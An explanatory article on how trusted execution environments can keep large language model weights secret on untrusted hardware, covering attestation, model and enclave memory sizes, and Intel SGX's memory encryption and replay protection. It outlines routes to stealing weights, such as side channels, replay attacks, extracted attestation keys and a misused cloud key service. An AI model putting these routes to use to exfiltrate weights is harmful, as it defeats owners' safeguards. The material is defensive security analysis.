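# How much of a large language model's weights a trusted execution environment can protect

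## What is a trusted execution environment, and from whom could it protect a model's weights?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer's processor and memory that neither the rest of the machine, including the operating system, nor the machine's administrator can read. Phones have long used TEEs to hold fingerprint data and payment keys, and cloud companies rent out servers with TEEs to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. A newer idea is to use a TEE to keep a large language model's weights secret while the model runs on somebody else's hardware. An AI company could then install its model in a hospital's server room, or on a few million phones, without giving anyone a file they could copy.

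On many devices, the memory a TEE protects is far smaller than a language model, so part of the model has to stay outside, where the machine's owner can read it.

### What there is to steal

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The American research institute RAND describes them in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In mid-2025, the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

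Nearly all the weights sit in matrices, and most of the matrices sit in layers. In a transformer, the design behind practically every current language model, each layer is a block with the same parts in the same order. Take Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each of its 32 blocks does this to the vector:

1. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned number.
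2. Self-attention multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, blends their values according to how well they match, and sends the blend through a fourth matrix. The block adds the result back onto the vector.
3. Another normalisation follows, with its own learned numbers.
4. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by two matrices, each of which widens it to 11,008 numbers. It applies an activation function to one of the wide vectors, multiplies the two together entry by entry, and uses a last matrix to return to 4,096. The block adds this result back on as well.

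The four attention matrices hold 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 67 million. The three feed-forward matrices hold 3 × 4,096 × 11,008, about 135 million. The two normalisations together hold 8,192. The activation function, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), is a fixed formula and has no weights. The matrices therefore hold nearly all of the model's weights, and they also account for most of the computation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) traced a run of this model in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found that the blocks took 99.9% of the time, and that the normalisations took only about 3% of the time within a block.

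Everything in that list is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights and knows the order of the operations (the architecture) can run the model on a large enough computer and get the same behaviour as its owner. They don't need the training data, and they don't have to repeat the training run, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. A stolen copy would also run without the owner's external safeguards, such as the separate classifiers Anthropic uses to monitor the inputs and outputs of its stronger models and block help with biological weapons.

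That is why the laboratories treat theft as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described weights as "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability" and announced tighter security for them. According to its *Risk Report: February 2026*, the company aims to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but treats nation states and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026 that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 keeps out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

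Those ratings concern data that the laboratories hold themselves. On its own systems, a laboratory can cap the rate at which data leaves the network or require a second employee to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic does both. Neither measure helps once the model is on a customer's machine, because the customer runs the network and approves access.

Encryption can protect a stored weights file, but the processor normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it, would avoid this in principle. But Chrapek and colleagues say it can take up to 10,000 times the normal computation, and minutes for a single pass through a small image classifier. That rules it out for a language model. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and protecting them from the machine's owner depends on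 doing so where the owner can't look.

### How a model owner hands over the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties that define a TEE. Not even the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read the TEE's memory. The hardware disables debugging tools, such as breakpoints and traces, inside it. The TEE can also produce a signed proof of which program it is running, a process called remote attestation.

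People call the protected region an enclave, a term from Intel's SGX technology that now applies to most TEEs. Everything else is the untrusted side: the operating system, ordinary RAM, the disk, and any GPU without its own protection.

The processor enforces isolation by blocking other software from accessing memory inside the enclave. Memory encryption protects against someone who bypasses the processor and reads the memory chips directly. The processor encrypts enclave data before writing it to RAM and decrypts it when reading it back, so the chips hold that data only as ciphertext.

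Attestation is easiest to follow through a case. Suppose the AI company wants to run its model on the hospital's server, and trusts neither the hospital nor its IT staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the encrypted file. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. The hospital's ordinary software starts the enclave and loads a program into it. The program is a generic model loader with no secrets in it, and both sides can read its source code.
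3. The hardware measures the program, that is, it computes a hash: a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
4. The enclave obtains a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves it. The public key goes into an attestation document along with the measurement, and the hardware signs the document.
5. The hospital's software passes the document on to the key server.
6. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
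7. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside its own memory and starts answering questions.

The hospital's machines carry every message in this exchange and can record all of them, but the recordings are of no use to the hospital. The hospital could forward a genuine attestation document and keep the reply, but the fresh key pair ensures that only the enclave can decrypt that reply.

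The scheme proves which program is running, but that program may still have flaws. If the loader has a bug that writes weights into an error message, the hardware will attest to the buggy loader. The company also needs to know that the measurement matches the source code it read. For that, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical. When somebody finds a flaw, the key server has to stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker can install the old loader, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw.

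### Four kinds of TEE

What counts as "inside" varies a good deal between products.

| What it protects | Examples | What the model owner trusts besides the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One process | Intel SGX | The program and a thin software layer under it |
| A whole virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A full operating system and its services |
| A phone's secure world | Arm TrustZone | The phone maker's small secure system and the other apps in it |
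| A GPU | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The GPU's firmware, and a CPU TEE beside it |

SGX requires trusting the least software, but for a long time it was the most awkward to use. With Intel's original toolkit, programmers had to split an application by hand into secure and insecure sections. Chrapek and colleagues avoided this by using Gramine, a small "library operating system" that runs beneath an unmodified program and handles its requests to the outside. They still ran into system calls that Gramine only partly supported.

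TDX puts the entire virtual machine inside the enclave, so standard AI software runs on ordinary Linux without changes. However, any weakness in that Linux system is then also a weakness inside the enclave. Under TDX, users must also handle some things that Gramine does automatically, such as disk encryption.

TrustZone divides a phone's processor between a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. Unlike the other TEEs discussed here, its basic design enforces isolation but leaves memory encryption and attestation to the chip and phone makers. An app developer generally needs the phone maker's permission to put anything in the secure world. A GPU's TEE matters because large models mostly run on GPUs, and if the GPU has no TEE, the weights must leave the enclave for the GPU to use them.

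### Who is trying to read the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE: the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Several quite different kinds of people could have that control.

For a model on a phone or in a customer's building, the most important potential attacker is the device's owner. With root access (full administrative rights), the owner can read all ordinary memory, replace any software on the untrusted side, and stop and restart the enclave at will. Isolation is designed to protect against an owner with these powers, but it does not reliably stop side-channel attacks, in which the attacker observes the enclave's effects on shared parts of the processor, such as the timing of its caches, and infers the data from them. SGX does not protect against side channels by itself, and controlling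 the operating system makes them easier to exploit. In an attack called MicroScope, the operating system replays the same stretch of enclave code until the attacker has enough noisy measurements to get a clear result.

A cloud administrator has the same powers over rented servers, and can also get the weights without touching the enclave if the model owner keeps the decryption key in the cloud company's own key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a thief with a stolen administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to give themselves access, and decrypt the weights. Attestation would not prevent this, even if it worked perfectly. Moving the key server to the model owner's premises removes this route, but the owner must then build and guard the server.

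Another tenant on the same cloud server starts with much less access, controlling only their own virtual machine. To reach the weights, they must either break out through a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) or use a side channel. A TEE protects strongly against a break-out, since even the hypervisor cannot read the enclave.

An attacker with physical access can also try a cold boot attack, which means cutting the power and reading the memory chips before their contents fade. Memory encryption defends against this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count physical attacks among the risks inherent in the hardware, which a model owner can do little about except choose the hardware carefully and patch it. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, the general name for working inside TEEs, for models that need its two highest security levels, and it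 calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack. That protection is a last line of defence in a guarded data centre, but it is closer to the first in the hospital's server room, where the attacker would be the device's owner and could work without a time limit.

These protections are not absolute. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make access to the enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack". New research can suddenly make an attack viable. In 2020, for example, researchers published SGAxe, an attack that extracted the attestation keys from Intel's SGX processors. An attacker with such a key can pose as a genuine Intel machine, and a key server following the steps above would send them the key that decrypts the weights. Intel issued fixes.

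A TEE also protects weights only while they are inside it. If the company trained the model on ordinary servers, or left an unencrypted backup somewhere, a thief will try to steal the weights from there instead.

### Copying a model and imitating it

No TEE prevents distillation, which is another way to take a model. An attacker sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a different model on them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the enclave, because distillation uses only the outputs it is meant to release.

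Distillation happens on a large scale. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains the attack as sending millions of queries to build a training set. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions.

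An attacker who copies a model's weights has the exact model, ready to run, whereas one who imitates the model from its answers has to pay to train a new model that only approximates the original. News coverage tends to call both "stealing AI". A company can also use different defences against imitation, such as vetting accounts, limiting queries and looking for suspicious patterns. It could build a query limit into the enclave's program, but the protection would then come from the program rather than the enclave, and the attacker would still receive every answer within the limit.

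Security researchers call the model under attack the victim model and the attacker's imitation a surrogate model. The black-box baseline is how good a surrogate the attacker can build from the victim's answers alone. A TEE can't hold the attacker below this baseline, because the attacker can still ask the model questions even when every weight is inside the enclave. When some weights are outside, the attacker can use them along with the answers, and the damage is how much the surrogate improves over the baseline.

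## How does the memory a model needs compare with the secure memory available?

How many weights have to stay outside the enclave depends on how much memory the model uses while it runs and how much memory the TEE protects. A small language model can fit in about 3 GB, while the largest open ones need more than a terabyte. Secure memory ranges from 15 MB on one hobbyist board to a terabyte on a server with two processors. A result for one model on one chip therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different model or chip.

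A megabyte (MB) is a million bytes, and a mebibyte (MiB) is 1,048,576 bytes, about 5% more. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 7% more than a gigabyte (GB). Hardware makers often write MB or GB when they mean MiB or GiB. The difference matters only in the few comparisons between models and enclaves that are close.

### The weights

The memory for the weights is a single multiplication:

weight memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

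Developers commonly release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Quantisation can shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, so that it fits in 8 or 4 bits. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually only slightly at 8 bits and more at 4.

The seven matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B hold

4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 202,375,168 weights.

One layer therefore takes 405 MB at 16 bits, 202 MB at 8 bits and 101 MB at 4 bits. The 32 layers together take 12.95 GB at 16 bits. The model's configuration file, which a user posted on NVIDIA's developer forum in *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, lists a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A table at the start of the model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a separate matrix of the same size at the end turns the last vector into a score for every token. The table and matrix add 262 million weights,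 or 0.52 GB, so the whole model has 6.74 billion weights and takes 13.5 GB at 16 bits.

At 4 bits the formula gives 3.4 GB for the whole model, a saving of 75%. Real savings are a little smaller because a quantised file usually also stores scaling factors, which turn the rounded values back into ordinary numbers, and may keep some matrices at higher precision. Feng, Dong and Wang got a 70% saving from 4-bit quantisation in *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models*.

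### The KV cache

Self-attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens each time the model produces a new one. Calculating them again every time would be a waste, so the program keeps them in memory. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has a key and a value. Heads are the shorter pieces into which attention splits its vectors, so that it can make several comparisons in parallel. Llama 2 7B has 32 key-value heads of 128 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is

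2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes,

or 512 KiB for every token. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, give 1 MiB for the same model because they count four bytes per number. The model accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and a conversation of that length fills 2 GiB. Weights and cache together then come to 15.6 GB.

Later designs have much smaller caches. In grouped-query attention, as Raschka explains, several query heads share one key-value head, which leaves fewer keys and values to store. Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model about the same size as Llama 2 7B, has only 4 key-value heads per layer. Yang and colleagues put its cache at 112 KiB per token at four bytes per value, compared with 1 MiB for Llama 2 7B on the same basis. Some models also keep the full history in only some of their layers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b keeps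 it in half of its 36 layers, and Red Hat estimates that its cache grows by about 36 KB per token.

These figures are for one conversation. A server that answers many users at once needs a cache for each of them. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B with up to 512 requests at a time, each with 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. The formula gives a total cache of 64 GiB for 512 such requests, about five times the size of the weights.

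Even a model owner who cares only about the weights may have reason to keep the cache in secure memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) protect it in *TZ-LLM*, a system for running models inside a phone's TrustZone, and count it among the intermediate results that could help someone steal the model. The cache is also sensitive for the user because an attacker can reconstruct a conversation from it, as Yang and colleagues describe.

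### Larger models

The formula for weight memory works the same way at any size.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The 70-billion-parameter model has ten times the weights of Llama 2 7B but a smaller cache per token. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, calculates the cache per token as 2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 × 2 bytes, or 327,680 bytes. However, the model also accepts much longer texts. Its cache takes 10 GiB for a prompt of 32,768 tokens and 40 GiB at its limit of 128K tokens.

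Kimi K3 is the largest of the four. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on July 27, 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most layers contain many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the router picks 16 of the 896 experts, so only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are used for each token.

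The 104 billion weights used for one token would take only 52 GB at 4 bits, but the router chooses experts again in every layer for every token, and the next token may need a different sixteen. *Tying the Loop* (2026), a paper on shrinking such models, makes the general point that although few of the weights are active for any one token, all of them have to be in memory. An enclave could fetch experts from outside as the router selects them, but this is a form of paging and has its own drawbacks.

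According to Kimi K3's published dimensions, the vectors that go into and out of each expert have 3,584 numbers, and those inside it have 3,072. If each expert has three matrices, as the feed-forward part of Llama does, it has about 33 million weights. With 896 experts in each of the 92 layers that use them, the total is 2.7 trillion weights, close to the published figure, so the assumption seems right. At 4 bits per weight, one expert takes 16.5 MB and the experts of one layer take 14.8 GB, which is more than all of Llama 2 7B takes at 16 bits.

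Kimi K3 also can't be shrunk as much further, because Moonshot AI already releases it with 4-bit weights. The table includes 16-bit and 8-bit figures for comparison. Kimi K3's rival DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, all the weights would take up 800 GB.

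### Activations and code

The enclave also needs room for activations, the intermediate vectors that pass through the layers. For a single token, the widest vector in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 numbers and takes up only 22 KB. But the model processes many tokens together when it reads a prompt, and for 4,096 tokens these vectors take up 86 MiB. The feed-forward part needs two blocks of that size at the same time.

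Software can reduce memory use by splitting a prompt into smaller chunks, though this takes more steps. *SecureInfer* (2025), which divides a model between an SGX enclave and a GPU, similarly has to send data into the enclave in chunks. These chunks grow with the number of requests, the length of the text and the width of the model's vectors, so its designers had to budget enclave memory for all three.

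The program also takes up memory. A small, purpose-built inference program might need only a few megabytes, while the compiled libraries of a general AI framework can take up hundreds. An enclave that runs a whole virtual machine must also hold an operating system.

For a single user with a short prompt, these extras are modest. Wang and colleagues needed 8.4 GB to run Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights on a 512-token prompt, and 8 GB of that was weights. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a server with 512 GiB of RAM split between two processors, and report that the model was too large for one processor's memory. The formula gives 140 GB of weights, which should have fitted in half of the server's RAM. The software may have held more than one copy of the weights, for instance while rearranging them for the processor's matrix unit. The formulas give a minimum,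 and a real program can need much more.

### How much secure memory there is

Intel calls SGX's secure memory the Enclave Page Cache (EPC). On early chips, the computer set aside 128 MB for SGX, which used part of it for its own bookkeeping. *SGX-Aware Container Orchestration for Heterogeneous Clusters* (2018) puts the memory left for programs at 23,936 pages of 4 KiB each, or 93.5 MiB. Intel's support article *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)* gives a slightly higher figure of 96 MB. All the enclaves on a machine share this space, so one program may get less.

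Later chips doubled the reservation to 256 MB, of which enclaves could use 192 MB, according to *Montsalvat* (2023). In a support article last reviewed in June 2026, Intel gives 256 MB as the maximum for every Xeon server chip before the third generation of its Xeon Scalable line. Starting with that generation, Intel changed how SGX encrypts memory, which raised the maximum to 512 GB per processor, about 2,000 times as much.

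TrustZone's secure memory has no standard size. TrustZone protects up to eight continuous stretches of physical memory, which the device's software normally reserves at startup because a large continuous stretch is hard to find later. Yang and colleagues list the reservations on four boards and chips from the 2010s: 15 MiB on a Raspberry Pi 3, 16 MiB on a HiKey 960, 30 MiB on MediaTek's MT8173 and 32 MiB on Rockchip's RK3399. The RK3399 board had 4 GiB of RAM and reserved less than 1% of it for the secure world.

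| TEE | Secure memory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone, four boards and chips | 15 to 32 MiB | Yang and colleagues |
| SGX, early chips | 128 MB reserved, about 93.5 MiB usable | *SGX-Aware Container Orchestration for Heterogeneous Clusters* |
| SGX, largest before third-generation Xeon Scalable | 256 MB reserved, 192 MB usable | Intel; *Montsalvat* |
| SGX, Xeon E chips of 2021 (small servers) | 512 MB | Intel |
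| SGX, Xeon D-1700 to D-2800 (edge servers) | 64 GB | Intel |
| SGX, third-generation Xeon Scalable | up to 512 GB per processor | Intel |
| SGX, fourth generation | 128 or 512 GB, by model | Intel |
| SGX, fifth generation | 64, 128 or 512 GB, by model | Intel |
| SGX, Xeon 6 | 512 GB per processor, up to 1 TB on two | Intel |

The SGX figures are the maximum a chip supports. The EPC takes up part of the machine's ordinary RAM, so a server with 256 GB installed can't have a 512 GB EPC. The owner also has to enable the EPC in the machine's settings. The Xeon Max series has faster memory built into the processor package, but the EPC can only use the ordinary RAM.

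TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine have no separate pool of secure memory. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) noted that a program under AMD's SEV can use all of the virtual machine's memory. At the time, the usual figure for SGX was still 93.5 MiB. For SEV and Intel's TDX, the limit is essentially how much RAM someone has bought or rented.

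### SGX on consumer PCs

No current consumer processor from Intel has SGX. Intel introduced it in 2015 with the sixth generation of its Core chips, the ones in ordinary laptops and desktops, and deprecated it from the eleventh generation onwards. The copy protection on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs relied on SGX, and the computer maker ASUS tells customers in *Which Intel Platforms Can Be Used to Play Ultra HD Blue-Ray Discs?* that systems with eleventh-generation or newer Core chips can't play them.

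A November 2024 copy of Intel's list of processors that support SGX includes only Xeon chips, though Intel warns that the list may omit older models. TDX is also limited to Xeon servers. A company that wants to ship a secret model to customers' Intel PCs must therefore choose between old machines with a very small enclave and new ones without SGX.

### What fits

Dividing secure memory by the size of Llama 2 7B gives a poor result for the older hardware.

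| Secure memory | Share of the model at 16 bits | Layers at 16 bits | Layers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 MiB (largest of the four TrustZone reservations) | 0.25% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 93.5 MiB (early SGX) | 0.7% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 192 MiB (later SGX, before the large EPC) | 1.5% | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| 512 MiB (Xeon E) | 4% | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 64 GB (Xeon D) | 100% | all 32 | all 32 |

These counts assume that the enclave holds only weights, and even so, early SGX can't quite hold one layer at 4 bits. The layer takes 96.5 MiB, which is 3 MiB more than the usable EPC and half a megabyte more than Intel's higher figure of 96 MB.

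At 16 bits, each attention matrix in Llama 2 7B takes 32 MiB. The RK3399's secure world could hold one, but would have no room for the program that uses it. Early SGX could hold two attention matrices, out of the seven matrices in a layer, or a single feed-forward matrix of 86 MiB. But the model's normalisation weights take only about half a megabyte across all layers.

At 512 KiB per token, the KV cache would fill the whole of the early EPC after 187 tokens, roughly a paragraph of English. Yang and colleagues described the same problem with TrustZone. Earlier systems had fed small image classifiers through the secure world piece by piece, but a conversation of about 1,000 tokens can produce a cache more than ten times the size of such a classifier's weights.

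A program can exceed the EPC because SGX can move encrypted pages out to ordinary RAM and back. The weights stay secret, but the paging makes the program much slower. Software sets the size of TrustZone's reserved memory, so it can also be enlarged. Wang and colleagues do this while the device is running, reserving enough to hold the 8 GB of Llama 3 8B. The limit is then the device's total RAM, which they put at no more than 24 GB for ordinary smartphones. Llama 2 7B at 16 bits would use more than half of that.

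Servers have room for much larger models. A Xeon D with 64 GB of EPC can hold Llama 2 7B at 16 bits with a full KV cache and plenty of memory to spare, or a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. With 128 GB, the 70-billion-parameter model fits at 8 bits but is slightly too large at 16. A processor with 512 GB can hold it at 16 bits and have about 370 GB left, enough for eight conversations at the full 128K tokens. The 405-billion-parameter model fits in the same 512 GB at 8 bits, but at 16 bits it needs 810 GB and therefore a second processor. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs a second processor at 4 bits.

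Even then, Kimi K3 doesn't fit into SGX, because it needs 1.4 TB, which is more than two processors can provide. A TDX or SEV virtual machine on a server with 2 TB of RAM could in principle hold it, but it wouldn't be fast, because a CPU would be doing work that normally takes several GPUs.

### Which SGX?

SGX memory can therefore mean 93.5 MiB or 512 GB, and some recent papers do not make clear which. *SecureInfer*, from October 2025, describes language models on edge devices as short of memory, "especially in SGX enclaves", without giving a processor or memory size beside the claim. The claim is true of a 2018 laptop but not of a Xeon D, which Intel sells for edge devices and which could hold a 7-billion-parameter model four times over. *Montsalvat*, dated 2023, gives 256 MB as the maximum for "recent Intel processors", although Intel had launched Xeon D chips with 64 GB in early 2022.

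Feng and colleagues write in 2026 that most TEEs cannot meet the memory and computing demands of language models, but they then run models of up to 7 billion weights inside TDX. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) is more careful, attributing the small EPC to "early" enclaves and saying that TDX and SEV have more room for large models, though it gives no sizes for either. *SecScale JSA*, a paper on enclave design, avoids confusion by using the name SGX-Client for the discontinued version with 128 to 256 MB and SGX-Server for the one that reaches 512 GB.

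Intel's list of SGX processors gives conflicting figures for the secure memory that the large Xeons support. One sentence gives "512MB per CPU", but the table directly below it gives 512 GB for the same chips. The table is right, because the sentence also gives a total of 1 TB for two processors.

Limited secure memory is a common reason for leaving part of a model outside the enclave. On an old laptop or a phone with a fixed reservation, there may be no alternative. A current server has enough secure memory to hold a 7-billion-parameter model many times over, so the usual reason there is speed, since weights left outside the enclave can run on an ordinary GPU.

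## Why was secure memory small, and what was given up to enlarge it?

Early SGX chips had little secure memory because the processor, besides encrypting it, checked that any data read back from RAM was the latest version it had written there. The records for that check took up memory, space on the chip and time. Intel left the check out of its large server processors, which allowed the secure memory (the EPC) to grow from 256 MB to 512 GB. Since 2025, researchers have exploited the missing check with home-made hardware, which in one case cost less than 50 euros.

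### The memory encryption engine

Intel designed SGX so that only the inside of the processor has to be trusted. The memory chips are outside it, so Intel assumed an attacker could read them, change them, or save a copy of their contents and put it back later. Putting back old contents is called a replay attack. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) gives an example of the damage a replay attack could do. An attacker loads a forged program into an enclave and records its encrypted code from RAM. The attacker then loads the genuine program, which the processor measures, and overwrites its code with the recording. Without replay protection, the processor would run the forged program while attesting that it was the genuine one. On the hospital's server, the forged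 program could be a loader that writes the model's weights to disk.

Intel's defence was the memory encryption engine, a circuit between the processor's cache and RAM. It works on cache lines, the 64-byte blocks in which a processor moves data to and from memory, and it keeps a version number for each line. Whenever the processor writes a line to RAM, the engine does the following:

1. It increases the line's version number.
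2. It encrypts the line. AES, a standard cipher, turns the line's address and version into a string of random-looking bits, and the engine combines that string with the data:

   ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(secret key, address, version)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of the data where the string has a 1.
3. It computes a tag, a 56-bit number that depends on the ciphertext, the address, the version and further secret keys. Someone without the keys can't work out the right tag for a line they have changed.

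Because the version is always new, writing the same data twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts.

The chip has far too little room for all the versions and tags, so the engine stores them in RAM. Because an attacker could replay them there too, the engine protects the versions with a tree of counters whose top never leaves the chip. This is a variant of the hash tree, or Merkle tree, a standard way to check a lot of data against one small trusted value.

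A tree with a single level is enough to show how it works. Suppose the processor has written line A five times, B twice, C seven times and D once. RAM holds the four encrypted lines with their tags, and a list of their versions, (5, 2, 7, 1), which has its own tag. The list's tag also depends on a counter on the chip, which goes up with every write and now stands at 15. The processor then writes B a third time. The list becomes (5, 3, 7, 1), the counter moves to 16, and the engine computes new tags for B and for the list. An attacker who saved the earlier contents of RAM could now try several things:

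- They change one bit of B. Its tag no longer matches.
- They put back the old B with its old tag. That tag belongs to version 2, but the list has version 3.
- They put back the old list and its tag as well. Everything in RAM is now consistent, but the list's tag belongs to a counter of 15, and the chip has 16.

All of these fail because the attacker can't return the counter on the chip to an earlier value. When a tag doesn't match, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, so the computer hangs and has to restart with new keys. An attacker therefore gets one guess at a tag per restart, and Gueron calculates that guessing correctly would take about 2 million years on average on one machine.

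### What the tree costs

The real tree has more levels. One cache line holds eight counters and a tag, so each level of counters takes an eighth of the space of the level below. In Gueron's layout for a 128 MB reservation, 96 MB holds the enclave's data. Versions and tags take another 24 MB, and the next three levels take 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB. The top level fits in 4 KB on the chip, and the rest of the reservation is gaps that simplify addressing.

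In the same proportions, 512 GB of data would need 128 GB for versions and tags and about 9 GB for counters. The top level of the tree would grow to 16 MB, which is a lot of storage to build into a processor for this one purpose. The alternative is to add levels. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) points out that each new level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Going from 96 MB to 512 GB would take four more levels.

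But each level adds a lookup. To read and check one line, Gueron's engine may have to fetch six lines from RAM: the data, its tag, its version and three levels of counters. With four more levels, it might have to fetch ten. The engine has a small cache for versions and counters, which often cuts the number to two, and Gueron measured an average slowdown of only 5.5% on a standard benchmark that fitted into the protected region. A language model is a harder case because it reads nearly all its weights for every token. Even at two fetches per line, the engine would double the memory traffic for the weights.

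### The change to AES-XTS

Intel had expected programmers to put only small, sensitive pieces of an application in an enclave. By 2021, according to Johnson and colleagues, cloud customers had begun to put whole applications there. If Intel had kept the tree, the server's owner would have paid for the memory it occupied, and the customer's application would have run more slowly. Intel dropped the tree from its multi-processor servers, along with the versions and the tags.

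From the third generation of Xeon Scalable, SGX uses AES-XTS, a form of AES designed for storage, which needs no record of earlier writes:

ciphertext = AES-XTS(secret key, address, data)

Only the ciphertext has to be stored, so the EPC can extend into ordinary RAM without the extra 137 GB or the extra lookups. Encryption still slightly delays each memory access.

The formula no longer includes a version, so under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption, and Intel's technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026) compares it to a codebook. AES-XTS works on blocks of 16 bytes, so each cache line has four codebooks. An attacker who can watch the memory over time can see when an earlier value returns, and if they knew the value the first time, they can recognize it.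 A codebook for one address does not work at another, because the address changes the ciphertext.

This does not make the weights easy to read. A 16-byte block holds eight weights at 16 bits or 32 weights at 4 bits, and either way it has 2^128 possible values, too many to list in a dictionary. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so an attacker has few changes to observe. Cryptographic keys are a better target, because software that signs with a key may repeatedly fetch values from a short table, and the attacker only has to recognise which one it fetched. Activations change with every question and may also leak information. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of TEE attacks lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, in which the attacker learns from changes in encrypted memory.

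### What "integrity-protected" means

In a support article last reviewed in June 2026, Intel still describes the enlarged EPC as "integrity-protected". This is correct for software attacks, which Intel had to block by other means after it removed the tree.

Intel's main worry was aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same place in RAM. SGX blocks other software from the enclave's addresses, but an attacker could bypass this by finding a second, unguarded address for the same memory. The integrity tree would have detected any change made that way. Johnson and colleagues describe its replacement, which uses a spare bit in the servers' error-correction memory to mark each line that SGX has written. If other software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Firmware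 also checks at startup that no two addresses inside the EPC overlap.

The mark records who wrote a line but not when, so it can't be used to detect that someone has tampered with the hardware and put back an old copy of an enclave's line. Johnson and colleagues said in 2021 that the new design gave no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks.

Intel has since restored part of what it removed. Fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores offer a "cryptographic integrity" mode, which again stores a tag with each line. The tag is half as long as before, at 28 bits (29 in some passages of Intel's paper). It is stored in the error-correction memory, which avoids extra memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors. The tag covers the ciphertext, the address and the mark, but not a version number, so the second attack in the example above, putting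 back the old B with its old tag, would now succeed.

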